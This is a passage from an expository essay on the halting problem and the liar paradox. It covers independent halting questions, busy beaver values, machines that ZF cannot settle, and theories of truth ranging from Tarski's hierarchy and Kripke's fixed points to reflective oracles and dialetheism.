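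The argument also covers only detectors that never miss a virus and never flag a harmless program. Suppose programs in a system can alter one another only through a single named operation. A scanner that flags every program containing that operation always halts and catches every virus, including *contrary*. No theorem rules out such a scanner, though it would also flag ordinary installers, which users might find intolerable.

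In 2000 David Chess and Steve White of IBM described what seems to be a stronger result, a single virus that no detector can recognise without error. The virus rewrites part of its own text as it spreads, and for every detector, some possible version contains that detector and does the opposite of what the detector reports. The "single virus" is therefore an infinite family of texts. Each text either spreads or doesn't, so the question of whether it spreads has a correct answer.

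### What an independent halting question reveals

A finished run proves that a program halts, and PA can check it. This leads to a surprising conclusion:

1. Suppose PA doesn't prove "p halts".
2. If p did halt, PA would prove it.
3. So p never halts.

If PA can neither prove nor refute "p halts", then p runs forever, because if p halted, PA could prove it by checking each step of the run. This argument requires only that PA can check calculations, not that its axioms are true.

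A mathematician could settle a hard problem this way, by showing that it is independent, but not within PA. PA can carry out the three steps itself, so if it proved that "p halts" has no proof in PA, it would also prove that p never halts, and the question would not be independent. Anyone who shows that a halting question is independent of PA therefore has to assume something that PA cannot prove, usually that PA is consistent.

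The argument also works only if a finite run could confirm at least one of the possible answers, were that answer correct. The statement that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2 does not meet this condition. A finite search could not confirm it by finding many pairs or refute it by finding a long gap without one. If PA could neither prove nor refute the statement, that would not tell us whether it is true.

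### Conjectures as programs

Many conjectures state that every number passes a test that a program can run. A program can try the numbers in order and halt at the first failure, so the conjecture is true exactly when the program never halts. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Leng (2024) used the proof assistant Lean to verify a Turing machine that halts exactly when the conjecture is false, and reduced it to 25 states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) mentions a conjecture by Paul Erdős for which 15 states are enough.

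These programs don't consult a halting test, so no answer about them can affect what they do. Stoddart, who sides with Hehner about *twist*, accepts that a test for such search programs involves no inconsistency and would give mathematicians enormous power. He gives Fermat's last theorem as an example. A program searching for a counterexample would run forever, and a correct test would have reported this without Andrew Wiles's 150-page proof.

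The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out among the whole numbers. Aaronson presents in *Three announcements* a 744-state machine, built with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear, that halts exactly if the hypothesis has a counterexample. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checkers accept the proof's 17.4 million lines of Lean.

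So the 744-state machine never halts. Whether it halts was an open question until November 2026, but settling the question didn't change the machine. The program *no* was a correct decider for that question all along.

### The busy beaver function

Each value of Radó's busy beaver function encodes the answers to an enormous number of halting questions. Here BB(n) is the version that counts the steps before halting instead of the strokes printed. Its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

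To find a value, you list all the machines with n states, simulate them, discard those that show signs of never halting, and record how long the others take (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Discarding machines is the hard part, because each one that runs forever needs a proof that it does. A five-state machine has ten entries in its instruction table, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each entry is either "halt" or one of 20 combinations of a symbol to write, a direction and a next state, so there are 21¹⁰ possible tables, or about 16.7 trillion.

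A mostly amateur team completed the proof for five states in 2024, using the proof assistant Rocq. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean, except for the arguments about two difficult machines, Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. Those arguments were translated later that month.

With this value, we can decide in practice whether any five-state machine that starts on a blank tape will halt. We run the machine for 47,176,870 steps and check whether it has stopped.

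Nobody has such a number for six states, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed the value as unsolved in November 2026. The best lower bound comes from a machine found in June 2025 and can be described using three towers of exponents. The first is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. The second has as many 10s as the value of the first, and the third has as many 10s as the value of the second. BB(6) is larger than the value of the third tower.

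Finding BB(6) requires settling whether a machine called Antihydra halts. In Python, it amounts to this:

```
def antihydra():
    x, odds, evens = 8, 0, 0
    while odds <= 2 * evens:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            evens += 1
        else:
            odds += 1
        x = 3 * x // 2
```

The variable x starts at 8 and grows by half at each step, rounded down, so its values are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The program halts if the odd values ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. It will never halt if odd and even values keep turning up about equally often, but nobody has proved that they do. Whether it halts passes the first two tests, because it is a single question and no answer to it affects the sequence. The question may turn out to be independent of the usual axioms, but nobody has shown that, so for now it is an open question.

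### A machine that set theory cannot settle

The program *contra* searches for a proof about itself. Even if a program doesn't refer to itself, a theory may be unable to prove what it will do. One such program searches the theory's proofs for one that ends in "0 = 1". It halts exactly if the theory is inconsistent. If the theory is consistent, the program runs forever, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the theory can't prove that it does.

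Most of modern mathematics fits within *ZF*, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. ZFC is ZF with one more axiom, the axiom of choice, which makes no difference to which machines the theory can prove never halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* keeps a record of the smallest known machines whose halting ZF cannot settle, assuming that ZF is consistent and proves no false halting claims. These are some of the entries:

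| Date | States | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

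Builders of such machines write the search in a higher-level language and compile it into a table of states, so a better compiler produces fewer states. They can also save states by searching a theory with shorter axioms, provided ZF can prove that the two theories are *equiconsistent*, meaning that if either is consistent then so is the other. Wade left out one of the axioms of ZF, called regularity. Glazer's theory simplifies the axioms much further and seems to need only one pattern of axioms, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon.

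Independence depends on the theory, so a smaller machine doesn't always break the record. A later post by theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a 192-state machine, found in November 2026, that halts if and only if another set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. If New Foundations is consistent, it can't prove that this machine runs forever. ZF can, because it can prove that New Foundations is consistent.

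The 215-state machine also puts the value of BB(215) out of reach:

1. Suppose ZF proved that BB(215) is some particular number b.
2. If the machine halts at all, it halts within b steps.
3. If ZF is consistent, the machine is still running after b steps, and ZF can check this by calculation.
4. So ZF would prove that the machine never halts, and hence that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent ZF can't do this.

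ZF does prove that BB(215) has a value, because there are finitely many 215-state machines. It just can't prove which number it is.

The smallest n for which ZF can't determine BB(n) is therefore at least 6 and at most 215. A proof in Rocq or Lean doesn't by itself show that ZF can prove the same result, because both systems have a stronger logic than ZF. But BusyBeaverWiki notes that the Rocq proof of BB(5) uses nothing that ZF lacks, so ZF can determine BB(5). In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson asks whether ZF can determine BB(20), and he has conjectured that it can't.

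### Berry's paradox made precise

Some paradoxes turn into unprovable truths once we replace a vague word with an exact one. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, discusses the phrase "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". Only finitely many phrases are that short, so some numbers have no such description. Yet the phrase describes the smallest of these numbers in 19 syllables, which is a contradiction.

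The problem comes from the word "described", because whether the phrase describes a number depends on which numbers phrases describe, including the phrase itself. Suppose we instead call a number *complex* if no program shorter than a million characters prints it. Each program either prints a given number and halts or doesn't, whatever we call the number, so there is no feedback under the second test. All but finitely many numbers are complex.

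The paradox leaves a limit on proof, which Gregory Chaitin discovered. A program can search the proofs of ZF for one showing that some particular number is complex, and print the first such number it finds. This program needs far fewer than a million characters, so any number it printed would not be complex. The steps of the run would give a proof of this in ZF, and ZF would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, the search never succeeds, and ZF can't prove that any particular number is complex, even though infinitely many are.

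### Decidable but unprovable

An undecidable family always contains independent questions. Suppose a theory proved the right answer to every question in the family and never a wrong one. A program could then answer each question by searching the theory's proofs. That program would be a decider, which an undecidable family doesn't have. So any theory that proves no wrong answers about the family must leave some question in it unanswered.

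A result from physics shows that the reverse doesn't hold. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) considers quantum particles on a square grid. Each particle has d basic states, and a fixed rule assigns an energy to each pair of neighbours. The rule is *frustration-free* if, for every grid size, some state of the whole grid gives every pair its lowest possible energy at once.

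Checking a rule on one grid size is a finite calculation. Shiraishi proves that for each d there is a cutoff L(d) such that any rule that passes on an L(d) by L(d) grid passes on every grid. So for each fixed d a decider exists, even though there are infinitely many possible rules. The proof uses a theorem of David Hilbert's, which shows that an infinite list of polynomial conditions can be reduced to a finite part of it but doesn't identify which part.

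Yet one of these rules is frustration-free and ZFC can't prove it, if ZFC is consistent. Shiraishi constructs it as follows:

1. Take a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC.
2. Convert it into a finite set of square tiles that can cover the plane, with matching edges, exactly if the machine never halts.
3. Let each tile be one of the basic states of a particle, and add an energy penalty whenever two neighbouring tiles don't match.
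4. The rule is then frustration-free exactly if ZFC is consistent. ZFC can prove this equivalence, so a proof that the rule is frustration-free would give a proof in ZFC of its own consistency.

Both results can be true because, for the value of d in this construction, ZFC proves that some cutoff exists but cannot prove that any particular number is large enough. If it could, checking one finite grid would complete a proof that ZFC cannot give. No program can calculate a valid cutoff for every d either, because the cutoffs grow at least as fast as the busy beaver function.

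We can get the same combination more simply by asking, for each n, "Is n even, or does the 215-state machine halt?" If ZF is consistent, a program that only checks whether n is even is always right, but ZF can't prove the answer "no" for n = 1. Shiraishi's example is more interesting because the independent question arises from the physical problem itself instead of being added to an unrelated easy one.

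### Whether every halting question has an answer

The second test relies on the assumption that a fully written program either halts or runs forever. Realists about arithmetic accept this for every program. They take the whole numbers to be definite, so a program either stops after some number of steps or doesn't, regardless of what any theory can prove. On this view, BB(215) is one particular number.

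Constructivists, whose tradition goes back to L. E. J. Brouwer in the early 20th century, accept "A or B" only with a method for finding out which of the two holds. They therefore don't assert that the 215-state machine either halts or runs forever. For the same reason, they don't grant that either *yes* or *no* is always a correct decider. But they don't believe in a third possibility, because showing that both programs were wrong about p would require proving that p doesn't halt and also that it doesn't run forever, which is a contradiction in constructive logic too. They can still accept the argument that an independent halting question must have the answer "no", because it only refutes the supposition that p halts.

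Others are realists about halting but not about all of mathematics. Their usual example is Cantor's *continuum hypothesis*, which states that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute the hypothesis, as Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen (not the Cohen of the virus argument) showed in 1963. Gödel still thought the hypothesis had an answer that new axioms might reveal. The logician Solomon Feferman disagreed because he considered the whole numbers definite but the idea of an arbitrary set of them too vague to give the hypothesis a truth value.

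The two kinds of independence differ. Gödel and Cohen's methods produce versions of set theory's universe that contain the same whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is true in some of these universes and false in others, but the same programs halt in all of them. The 215-state machine can halt only in a universe with extra "whole numbers", larger than any we could reach by counting from 0, and only after one of these extra numbers of steps. Realists about arithmetic reply that "finite" has the wrong meaning in such a universe. Joel David Hamkins, who thinks set theory describes many universes of equal standing, objects that this reply assumes we already have a definite idea of "finite", which is the point in dispute.

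## Repairing a specification that contradicts itself

The specification requires *halts* to handle every program in its own language, including programs that call *halts*, to answer every time, to answer only "yes" or "no", and to be correct every time. Dropping any one of these requirements removes the contradiction with *twist*. The liar argument also depends on several requirements, and most remedies for *halts* have a counterpart among theories of truth.

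Philosophers routinely challenge any remedy that gives "This sentence is false" a third status. They construct a new sentence, "This sentence is false or has the third status". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the *revenge problem*, and the new sentence is a *strengthened liar*. The programming version is a procedure that stops unless it receives a "yes", so any third response makes it stop.

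### Separate the levels

Let halts₀ be an oracle that must be right only about programs that call no oracle. Its specification therefore doesn't cover the *twist* that calls halts₀. If halts₀ returns "no" for every program that calls an oracle, *twist* stops, so the answer is wrong, but halts₀ still meets its specification.

This *twist* still either halts or runs forever. A stronger oracle, halts₁, can decide halting for every program that calls halts₀ or no oracle, and it returns "yes" for *twist*. Programs that call halts₁ need halts₂, and so on. The halting proof applies at each level, so a program that may call halts₀ still cannot decide halting for all such programs. Turing introduced machines with oracles in 1939, and logicians call the step from one level to the next the *Turing jump*. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) notes that a machine with a halting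 oracle can predict ordinary machines but not, in general, other machines with an oracle.

Tarski separated languages in the same way. L₀ has no word for "true". L₁ adds "true₁", which applies only to sentences of L₀, L₂ adds "true₂" for sentences of L₀ and L₁, and so on. Nobody can write the liar in Tarski's system, because no sentence can apply "true" to sentences of its own level. If we allow "This sentence is not true₁" anyway, it is not true₁, because it does not belong to L₀. That is what it states, so it is true₂, just as halts₁ returns "yes" about the *twist* that calls halts₀.

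This repair fits ordinary speech poorly. "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" needs two different words for "true". In Kripke's example, Nixon and Jones each comment on everything the other says about Watergate. Even when what they say is harmless, their sentences have no place in the hierarchy, because each would have to be a level above the other. The same problem arises for two programs that consult oracles about each other.

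The hierarchy also needs a lowest level. If the levels went down forever, each sentence of Yablo's sequence could be one level below the sentence before it, and the contradiction would return.

The strengthened liar here is "This sentence is not true at any level". Its counterpart is a procedure that stops unless some oracle in the series returns "yes". The attack fails against oracles because a procedure that can consult the whole series belongs to none of the numbered levels, so a further oracle covers it, and the levels continue beyond the numbered ones. The attack is more serious for truth, because English already seems to contain the phrase "true at some level". Defenders of the hierarchy have to deny that any predicate has this meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the need to explain why as a problem for every hierarchical view.

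Tyler Burge replied in 1979 that context, rather than wording, sets the level of "true", and sets it so that the conversation makes sense. On this view, Nixon and Jones can talk normally, and someone who reasons that the liar sentence is not true, and is therefore true, has moved up a level partway through. Critics answer that avoiding a paradox is no evidence that the English word has such a hidden index.

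### Allow the test not to answer

Let D be any partial decider. Since D never returns a wrong answer, it cannot return "yes" or "no" about the *twist* that calls it, so *twist* waits forever for D to return.

This argument proves that *twist* never halts, so we can improve D by writing a new version that returns "no" for this *twist* and otherwise does what D does. The new version has its own *twist* and can be improved in the same way, so there is no best partial decider.

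A procedure that stops unless it receives a "yes" can wait only until some time limit. If it waits a million steps and then stops, it has halted, so D may still correctly return "yes" about it later. The strengthened attack therefore does not rule out partial deciders.

#### Stoddart's error message

Stoddart replaces the silence with an error message. His amended test covers *Skip*, *Loop* and the contrary program from his three-program example, here called *S1*. In Python it would look like this:

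```
def H1(p):
    if p == "Skip":
        return True
    if p == "Loop":
        return False
    if p == "S1":
        if called_from("S1"):
            error("Cannot terminate")
        return False
```

The test finds out where a call came from by looking up the return address, the place in the machine code where execution will resume. When *S1* runs, it calls the test, the message appears, and nothing further happens. Stoddart counts an error as non-termination, so *False* is the correct answer when the call comes from outside *S1*. He concludes that a program can compute whether *S1* halts, but cannot always communicate the result in the way the original specification required.

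The repaired test no longer gives one answer per program, since its answer depends on where the call comes from. This works for three programs but does not extend to a Turing-complete language, where a program could run a copy of the test inside an interpreter and make the return address look like an outside one. The program would then receive the outside answer and do the opposite.

Many languages also let a program catch an error and carry on:

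```
def twist2():
    try:
        answer = halts("twist2")
    except CannotTerminate:
        return
    if answer:
        while True:
            pass
```

If *halts* reports that *twist2* cannot terminate, *twist2* terminates. Stoddart's repair therefore needs errors that no program can catch.

A test can avoid even this contradiction by returning a weaker message. For example, a test can simulate a program for 1,000 steps, return "yes" if it has stopped, and otherwise return "don't know". This test always responds and is never wrong. A procedure that stops on receiving "cannot terminate" proves that answer wrong, but one that stops on receiving "don't know" does not, because "don't know" is not a claim about whether the procedure will stop.

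### Kripke's theory of truth

Kripke's 1975 theory allows sentences to have no truth value and uses Kleene's rules for combining such sentences. "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both parts are false, and otherwise has no value. "Not A" has no value if A has none.

Kripke assigns the values in stages. At stage 0 the word "true" applies to nothing, so only sentences that can do without it have values. At each later stage, "A is true" receives whatever value A had at the stage before. Here are six sentences, with a dash where there is no value:

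| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Snow is white" | true | true | true | true |
| B: "A is true" | – | true | true | true |
| C: "B is not true" | – | – | false | false |
| D: "A is true or C is true" | – | true | true | true |
| K: "K is true" (truth-teller) | – | – | – | – |
| L: "L is not true" (liar) | – | – | – | – |

D becomes true at stage 1, before C has a value, because one true part is enough to make it true. Later stages add values but never change existing ones, because under Kleene's rules a sentence that already has a value keeps it when gaps are filled.

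The stages continue past the finite ones. In the endless list "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true", and so on, each item calls the one before it true. The sentence "Every item in this list is true" receives its value only after all the finite stages, when Kripke collects their results and continues. Eventually a stage adds nothing new. At this stage, called the *least fixed point*, A and "A is true" are both true, both false, or both without a value. So the language contains its own truth predicate, which Tarski's undefinability theorem rules out for languages in which every sentence is true or false.

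The truth-teller K and the liar L never receive a value, because each would need to have one already. The least fixed point therefore doesn't distinguish them, although counting solutions did, since K has two and L has none. Other fixed points do distinguish them. If we mark K true or false at the start, it keeps that value at every stage. If we mark L true, the next stage makes it false, and vice versa, so no fixed point gives L a value.

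#### Definitions that never return

Two short Python procedures behave like K and L at the least fixed point:

```
def truth_teller():
    return truth_teller()

def liar():
    return not liar()
```

Neither ever returns a value, although in practice Python stops with an error once the calls are nested too deeply. Computer scientists define what a recursive procedure computes using Kripke's method. Higuchi illustrates it with the factorial, starting with a function that has no values and applying the definition repeatedly. The first application gives the value at 0, the next the value at 1, and the least fixed point is the whole factorial function. For *liar*, we also start with no value, but "not" applied to no value gives no value, so repeating the step never produces one.

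The match isn't exact. Python evaluates `or` from left to right, so `liar() or True` never returns, whereas Kleene's rule makes it true. Kripke's construction also continues past infinitely many stages, which no program can do.

*Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) takes a more computational approach. In grounded arithmetic, a family of formal systems, one may assert a statement only if a terminating computation backs it. The liar's computation never terminates, so the system proves neither the liar nor its negation. One member of the family can make general statements about its own computations but cannot certify that its unbounded searches have definite yes-or-no answers.

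#### The cost of gaps

Kripke gives up excluded middle, since "L is true or L is not true" has no truth value when L is the liar sentence. He also loses the T-schema as a general statement, because when "if A then B" is read as "not A, or B", even "If L is true, then L" has no truth value. People can still infer "A is true" from A, and A from "A is true", but they cannot use this conditional to state that the two are equivalent for every sentence.

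The strengthened liar is "This sentence is false or has no value". If it is true, then it is false or has no value. If it is false or has no value, then it is true, because that is what it states. Kripke's language avoids the contradiction only because it has no phrase that means "has no value". We can correctly say that L has no value, but we say so in a richer language. Kripke acknowledged this when he wrote that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us."

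"L is neither true nor false" doesn't work as a substitute, because under Kleene's rules it is equivalent to "L is both true and false" and so has no truth value either. A defender of truth-value gaps has to refuse to assert either sentence or its negation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies:

- Vann McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames hold, in effect, that L's failure to be true is a further fact, which the word "true" does not have to express.
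- Hartry Field adds an infinite series of operators meaning "determinately", each stronger than the last. L is not determinately true, and a sentence that denies its own determinate truth needs a stronger operator from the series.
- Others return to classical logic by treating every sentence without a value as not true. Feferman wrote axioms for this approach. With release added, they prove L and also prove that L is not true, which critics find hard to accept.

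Partial deciders avoid contradiction because, provably, no program can always detect when an answer will never come. Kripke's language avoids it similarly, because it cannot express that a sentence has no truth value. English speakers do seem able to say this, so Kripke's theory is more convincing as a design for a formal language than as an account of ordinary speech.

### Let the answer change

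The specification could also allow a halting test to revise its answer. The test would first display "no", then simulate the program and change the display to "yes" if the program stops. The display changes at most once, and its final answer is right for every program.

*Twist* cannot defeat this test, because it would have to do the opposite of the final answer and cannot determine whether the current answer is final. If it stops while the display reads "no", the display changes to "yes", and if it never stops, "no" was right. A procedure meant to stop unless the display settles on "yes" fails for the same reason. The user can never be certain of a "no", since it may later change to "yes". Computer scientists call a function *limit computable* if a program can produce a series of guesses for each value that eventually settles on the right one.

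The matching theory of truth is the *revision theory* of Nuel Belnap and Anil Gupta. It starts with a guess about which sentences are true and repeatedly recalculates. "'Snow is white' is true" settles on true whatever the guess. The truth-teller keeps its initial value. The liar switches at every step, and under the theory this failure to settle is the correct description of the liar. A strengthened liar, "This sentence does not settle on true", can be kept out only if "settles" belongs to a richer language than the one whose sentences are being revised.

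### Restrict the language

The proof assistants Agda and Rocq are also programming languages. By default they reject a recursive definition unless they can check that the recursion ends, for instance because every call works on a smaller piece of the input. All accepted programs stop, so a correct halting test can always return "yes", as with L1 and TINY. *Twist* fails the check because one of its branches loops forever.

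Such a language cannot contain an evaluator for its own programs. The argument follows a result in Higuchi's survey:

1. List all the language's programs that take a number and return 0 or 1. Let F(n, m) be the result of running program n on m.
2. All these programs stop, so F always has a value, and a Python program can compute it.
3. If the language could express F, it could also express h(n) = 1 − F(n, n).
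4. But h differs from program n on the input n, for every n. So h is not in the list, and the language cannot express F.

A Python program can compute h and always stop, but h could not be written in Agda or Rocq. Any language that guarantees its programs stop, and whose programs a computer can list, lacks some function of this kind. Programmers often work around this with an evaluator that takes a step limit as an extra input and stops when it reaches the limit.

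The strengthened attack on *halts* is harmless here, because a procedure that stops unless it receives a "yes" stops anyway. An attacker has to target a different property, such as a procedure's output. A procedure that gets a prediction of its own output and returns the opposite would always stop, as long as the predictor stops. But this procedure can't be built without a predictor, and none is available because a general predictor of outputs is an evaluator.

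#### Restricting the T-schema

Some theories of truth likewise keep classical logic and accept the T-schema only for approved sentences. The schema is consistent if we limit it to sentences without negation. Halbach proposed a looser rule, which excludes sentences in which "true" stands under an odd number of negations. This rule allows the truth-teller and excludes the liar, but it also excludes harmless sentences such as "'2 + 2 = 5' is not true".

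Paul Horwich suggested keeping every instance of the schema that causes no trouble. McGee showed in 1992 that this rule is unusable, since there are uncountably many ways to choose as many instances as consistency allows, and no program can list the instances in any of these choices. The designers of Agda and Rocq face a similar limit, because no checker can accept exactly the programs that stop.

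Every restriction of this sort has a strengthened liar. If we call the approved sentences healthy, then one is the sentence C, defined as "C is not both healthy and true".

1. Suppose C does not hold. Then C is both healthy and true. The T-schema applies to healthy sentences, so C holds after all. This is a contradiction, so C holds.
2. Suppose C is healthy. Since C holds, the T-schema makes it true. Then C is both healthy and true, which is what it denies. So C is not healthy.

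The theory therefore proves C and also proves that C is not healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this observation to William Reinhardt and Andrew Bacon. The two results don't contradict each other, so the repair still works, but its defenders cannot adopt the natural rule that everything they prove is healthy. Some philosophers regard this as a revenge problem, and others as just how such theories treat the liar.

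#### Using an input only once

The halting proof needs a language in which a program can use its input twice. Bergstra and Middelburg's class of programs without duplication contains its own halting test. *Noncontractive* logics restrict reasoning in a similar way, by rejecting the rule that a conclusion reached by using a premise twice also follows from using it once.

The liar argument depends on using one supposition twice. If we suppose that L is true, release gives L, which is the sentence "L is not true". We then need the supposition again to get a contradiction. Without the rule that lets us reuse a premise, the contradiction follows from two copies of the supposition but not from one. Giving up the rule is a serious loss, because ordinary arguments constantly reuse their premises.

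### Restrict the memory

The halting theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ different states. If it receives no outside input, its current state determines the next one. Stoddart points out that counting the machine's steps with another n bits is enough to determine whether its program halts. If the program is still running after 2ⁿ steps, the machine has been in some state twice, so it will repeat the same steps forever.

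With 3 bits, the test takes at most 8 steps, but with 300 bits, which is less than 38 bytes, it has too many steps to finish in practice.

*Twist* does not refute the test, because the program and the counter together need 2n bits and do not fit into the n-bit machine. A more efficient test might need less memory. But if it left enough for the text of *twist* and its few extra instructions, *twist* would fit too, and the test would be wrong about it. So a correct test has to run outside the machine or take up nearly all of its memory.

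The strengthened attack connects the counter to the machine so that the program stops when the counter indicates that it never will, which makes the counter wrong. The calculation relied on the n bits determining everything the program does, but now the counter's bits affect it too. The combined machine has up to 2²ⁿ states and needs a larger counter of its own. Stoddart advises keeping the observer separate from what it observes.

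Memory size therefore works like a level in a hierarchy, much like the limited classes of sentences for which arithmetic can define truth.

### Allow random answers

Fallenstein and colleagues keep a single level. Their programs can flip coins and query an oracle about any program, including themselves. A query specifies a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a fraction p, and the question is whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p.

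- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle must return 1.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle must return 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either, at random.

An oracle that obeys these rules for every query is *reflective*. Each call uses fresh randomness, so two identical queries may receive different answers.

The liar-like program asks about itself with p = ½ and returns the opposite:

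M = 1 − O(M, ½)

Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1 to this query. Then M returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

1. If 1 − x is greater than ½, the oracle must return 1 every time. Then x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, which is not greater than ½.
2. If 1 − x is less than ½, the oracle must return 0 every time. Then x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, which is not less than ½.
3. So 1 − x = ½, which the third rule allows.

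Both the oracle and M behave like a fair coin. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must give this query a probability of exactly ½.

#### Why a reflective oracle exists

Negation has no fixed point among 0 and 1, but x ↦ 1 − x has one at ½. Allowing probabilities is not enough, though, because the oracle's required response jumps from 0 to 1 as the probability for M passes p. If the response had to be 0 when that probability equals p, M would have no solution. The third rule instead lets the oracle randomize between 0 and 1 with any probability in that case, which makes every value across the jump available.

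The oracle also has to satisfy all queries at once, and the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. A point is now a complete list of probabilities, one for every query and one for every program. Each list has a set of permitted revisions. The three rules limit the new probabilities for queries, and each program's next step determines the new probability for that program. If a program flips a fair coin, its new probability is the average of the probabilities for its two possible continuations.

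Every list has at least one permitted revision, and any mixture of a list's permitted revisions is also permitted. If a sequence of lists and their permitted revisions approach a limit, the limiting revision is permitted for the limiting list. Under these conditions, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some list is one of its own permitted revisions, and that list describes a reflective oracle.

#### What a reflective oracle cannot report

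A reflective oracle does not decide whether programs halt. For example, a version of *twist* could loop forever when the oracle returns 1 and return 1 when the oracle returns 0. When a program may run forever, the definition used by Wyeth and colleagues lets the oracle assign the missing probability to either output. The oracle can therefore return 1 every time, which makes *twist* loop forever. This satisfies the definition, even though the oracle's answer amounts to a prediction that a program that never returns will probably return 1.

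A strengthened liar for probabilities would be a program that returns 1 if its probability of returning 1 is at most ½, and 0 otherwise. In the first case that probability would be 1, and in the second it would be 0, so both cases are contradictory. The repair still works because no program can carry out this comparison. Queries can narrow down a probability to any desired precision, but when it exactly equals the value it is compared with, the answers may be random. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this blocks the diagonal argument.

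In logics with degrees of truth, which Jan Łukasiewicz studied in the 1920s, the liar can likewise be half true. The strengthened liar, "This sentence is at most half true", brings the paradox back if "at most half true" has a sharp cutoff, because the sentence must then be either completely true or completely false. A language can keep its fixed points only if it cannot express such cutoffs.

#### What reflective oracles are for

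Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a foundation for game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are programs that simulate each other, neither simulation ends. With a reflective oracle, each program can query the oracle to find which choice is more likely to win, and make that choice. Each player then chooses heads half the time, which is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

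Wyeth and colleagues apply the oracles to the *grain of truth problem*. Players who learn about one another should give some probability to the strategies the others use, even if the others are learning in the same way. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class, but the strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle form one. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approach their answers, though its output doesn't show how close it is.

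*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, 2025) uses reflective oracles to design idealised AI agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Such an agent has to predict other agents that are predicting it. The paper aims to make these predictions consistent and to find out when similar agents can cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence about the others.

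Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, instead seeks a predictor that belongs to the class of hypotheses it competes with. In *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction, the predictor mixes many hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight. No program can compute the forecasts of the best such mixture. A halting oracle makes them computable, but it also allows a larger class of hypotheses, whose best predictor cannot be computed even with that oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is in the class. Kusum shows that this predictor can learn partial patterns, such as when every second bit repeats the bit before it but the other bits follow no computable rule.

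### Accept the contradiction

Priest accepts the liar argument and its contradictory conclusion. His view, *dialetheism*, is that some sentences, including the liar, are both true and false. He keeps excluded middle and the T-schema but rejects explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies everything.

Priest's logic LP uses the same truth tables as Kripke's theory, but its third value means "both true and false" instead of "neither true nor false". A valid argument must never lead from premises that are at least true to a conclusion that is only false. Explosion fails this test because "L" and "not L" are each at least true, but "1 = 0" is only false.

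Priest also argues for a principle of uniform solution: "same kind of paradox, same kind of solution." If this covered *twist*, we would have to accept that *twist* both halts and doesn't halt. But a run is a sequence of states, and it halts if the sequence has a last one. A program that flips coins may halt on one run and not on another, but a single run that did both would need a state that had a successor and also had none. This can't happen in any finished version of *twist*, because the instructions either specify a next step or end the run.

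Priest's principle does not require the comparison either. The first condition in his general scheme for these paradoxes is that the collection in question exists. In the halting argument, we only suppose that *halts* exists, and rejecting that supposition leaves no contradiction to accept.

Rejecting explosion is more useful for texts than for program runs. If a manual gives two different weight limits for the same bridge, an engineer shouldn't infer that any load is safe. Similarly, a programmer can see that no answer about *twist* satisfies the specification of *halts* and still use the specification to conclude that the answer about *stop* is "yes".

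"This sentence is not true" poses no new problem for Priest, who calls it both true and not true. Critics instead point out that we often want to say an ordinary sentence such as "2 + 2 = 4" is *just* true, meaning true and not also false. In a theory with true contradictions, saying that a sentence is not false doesn't rule out that it is also false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this objection is serious.

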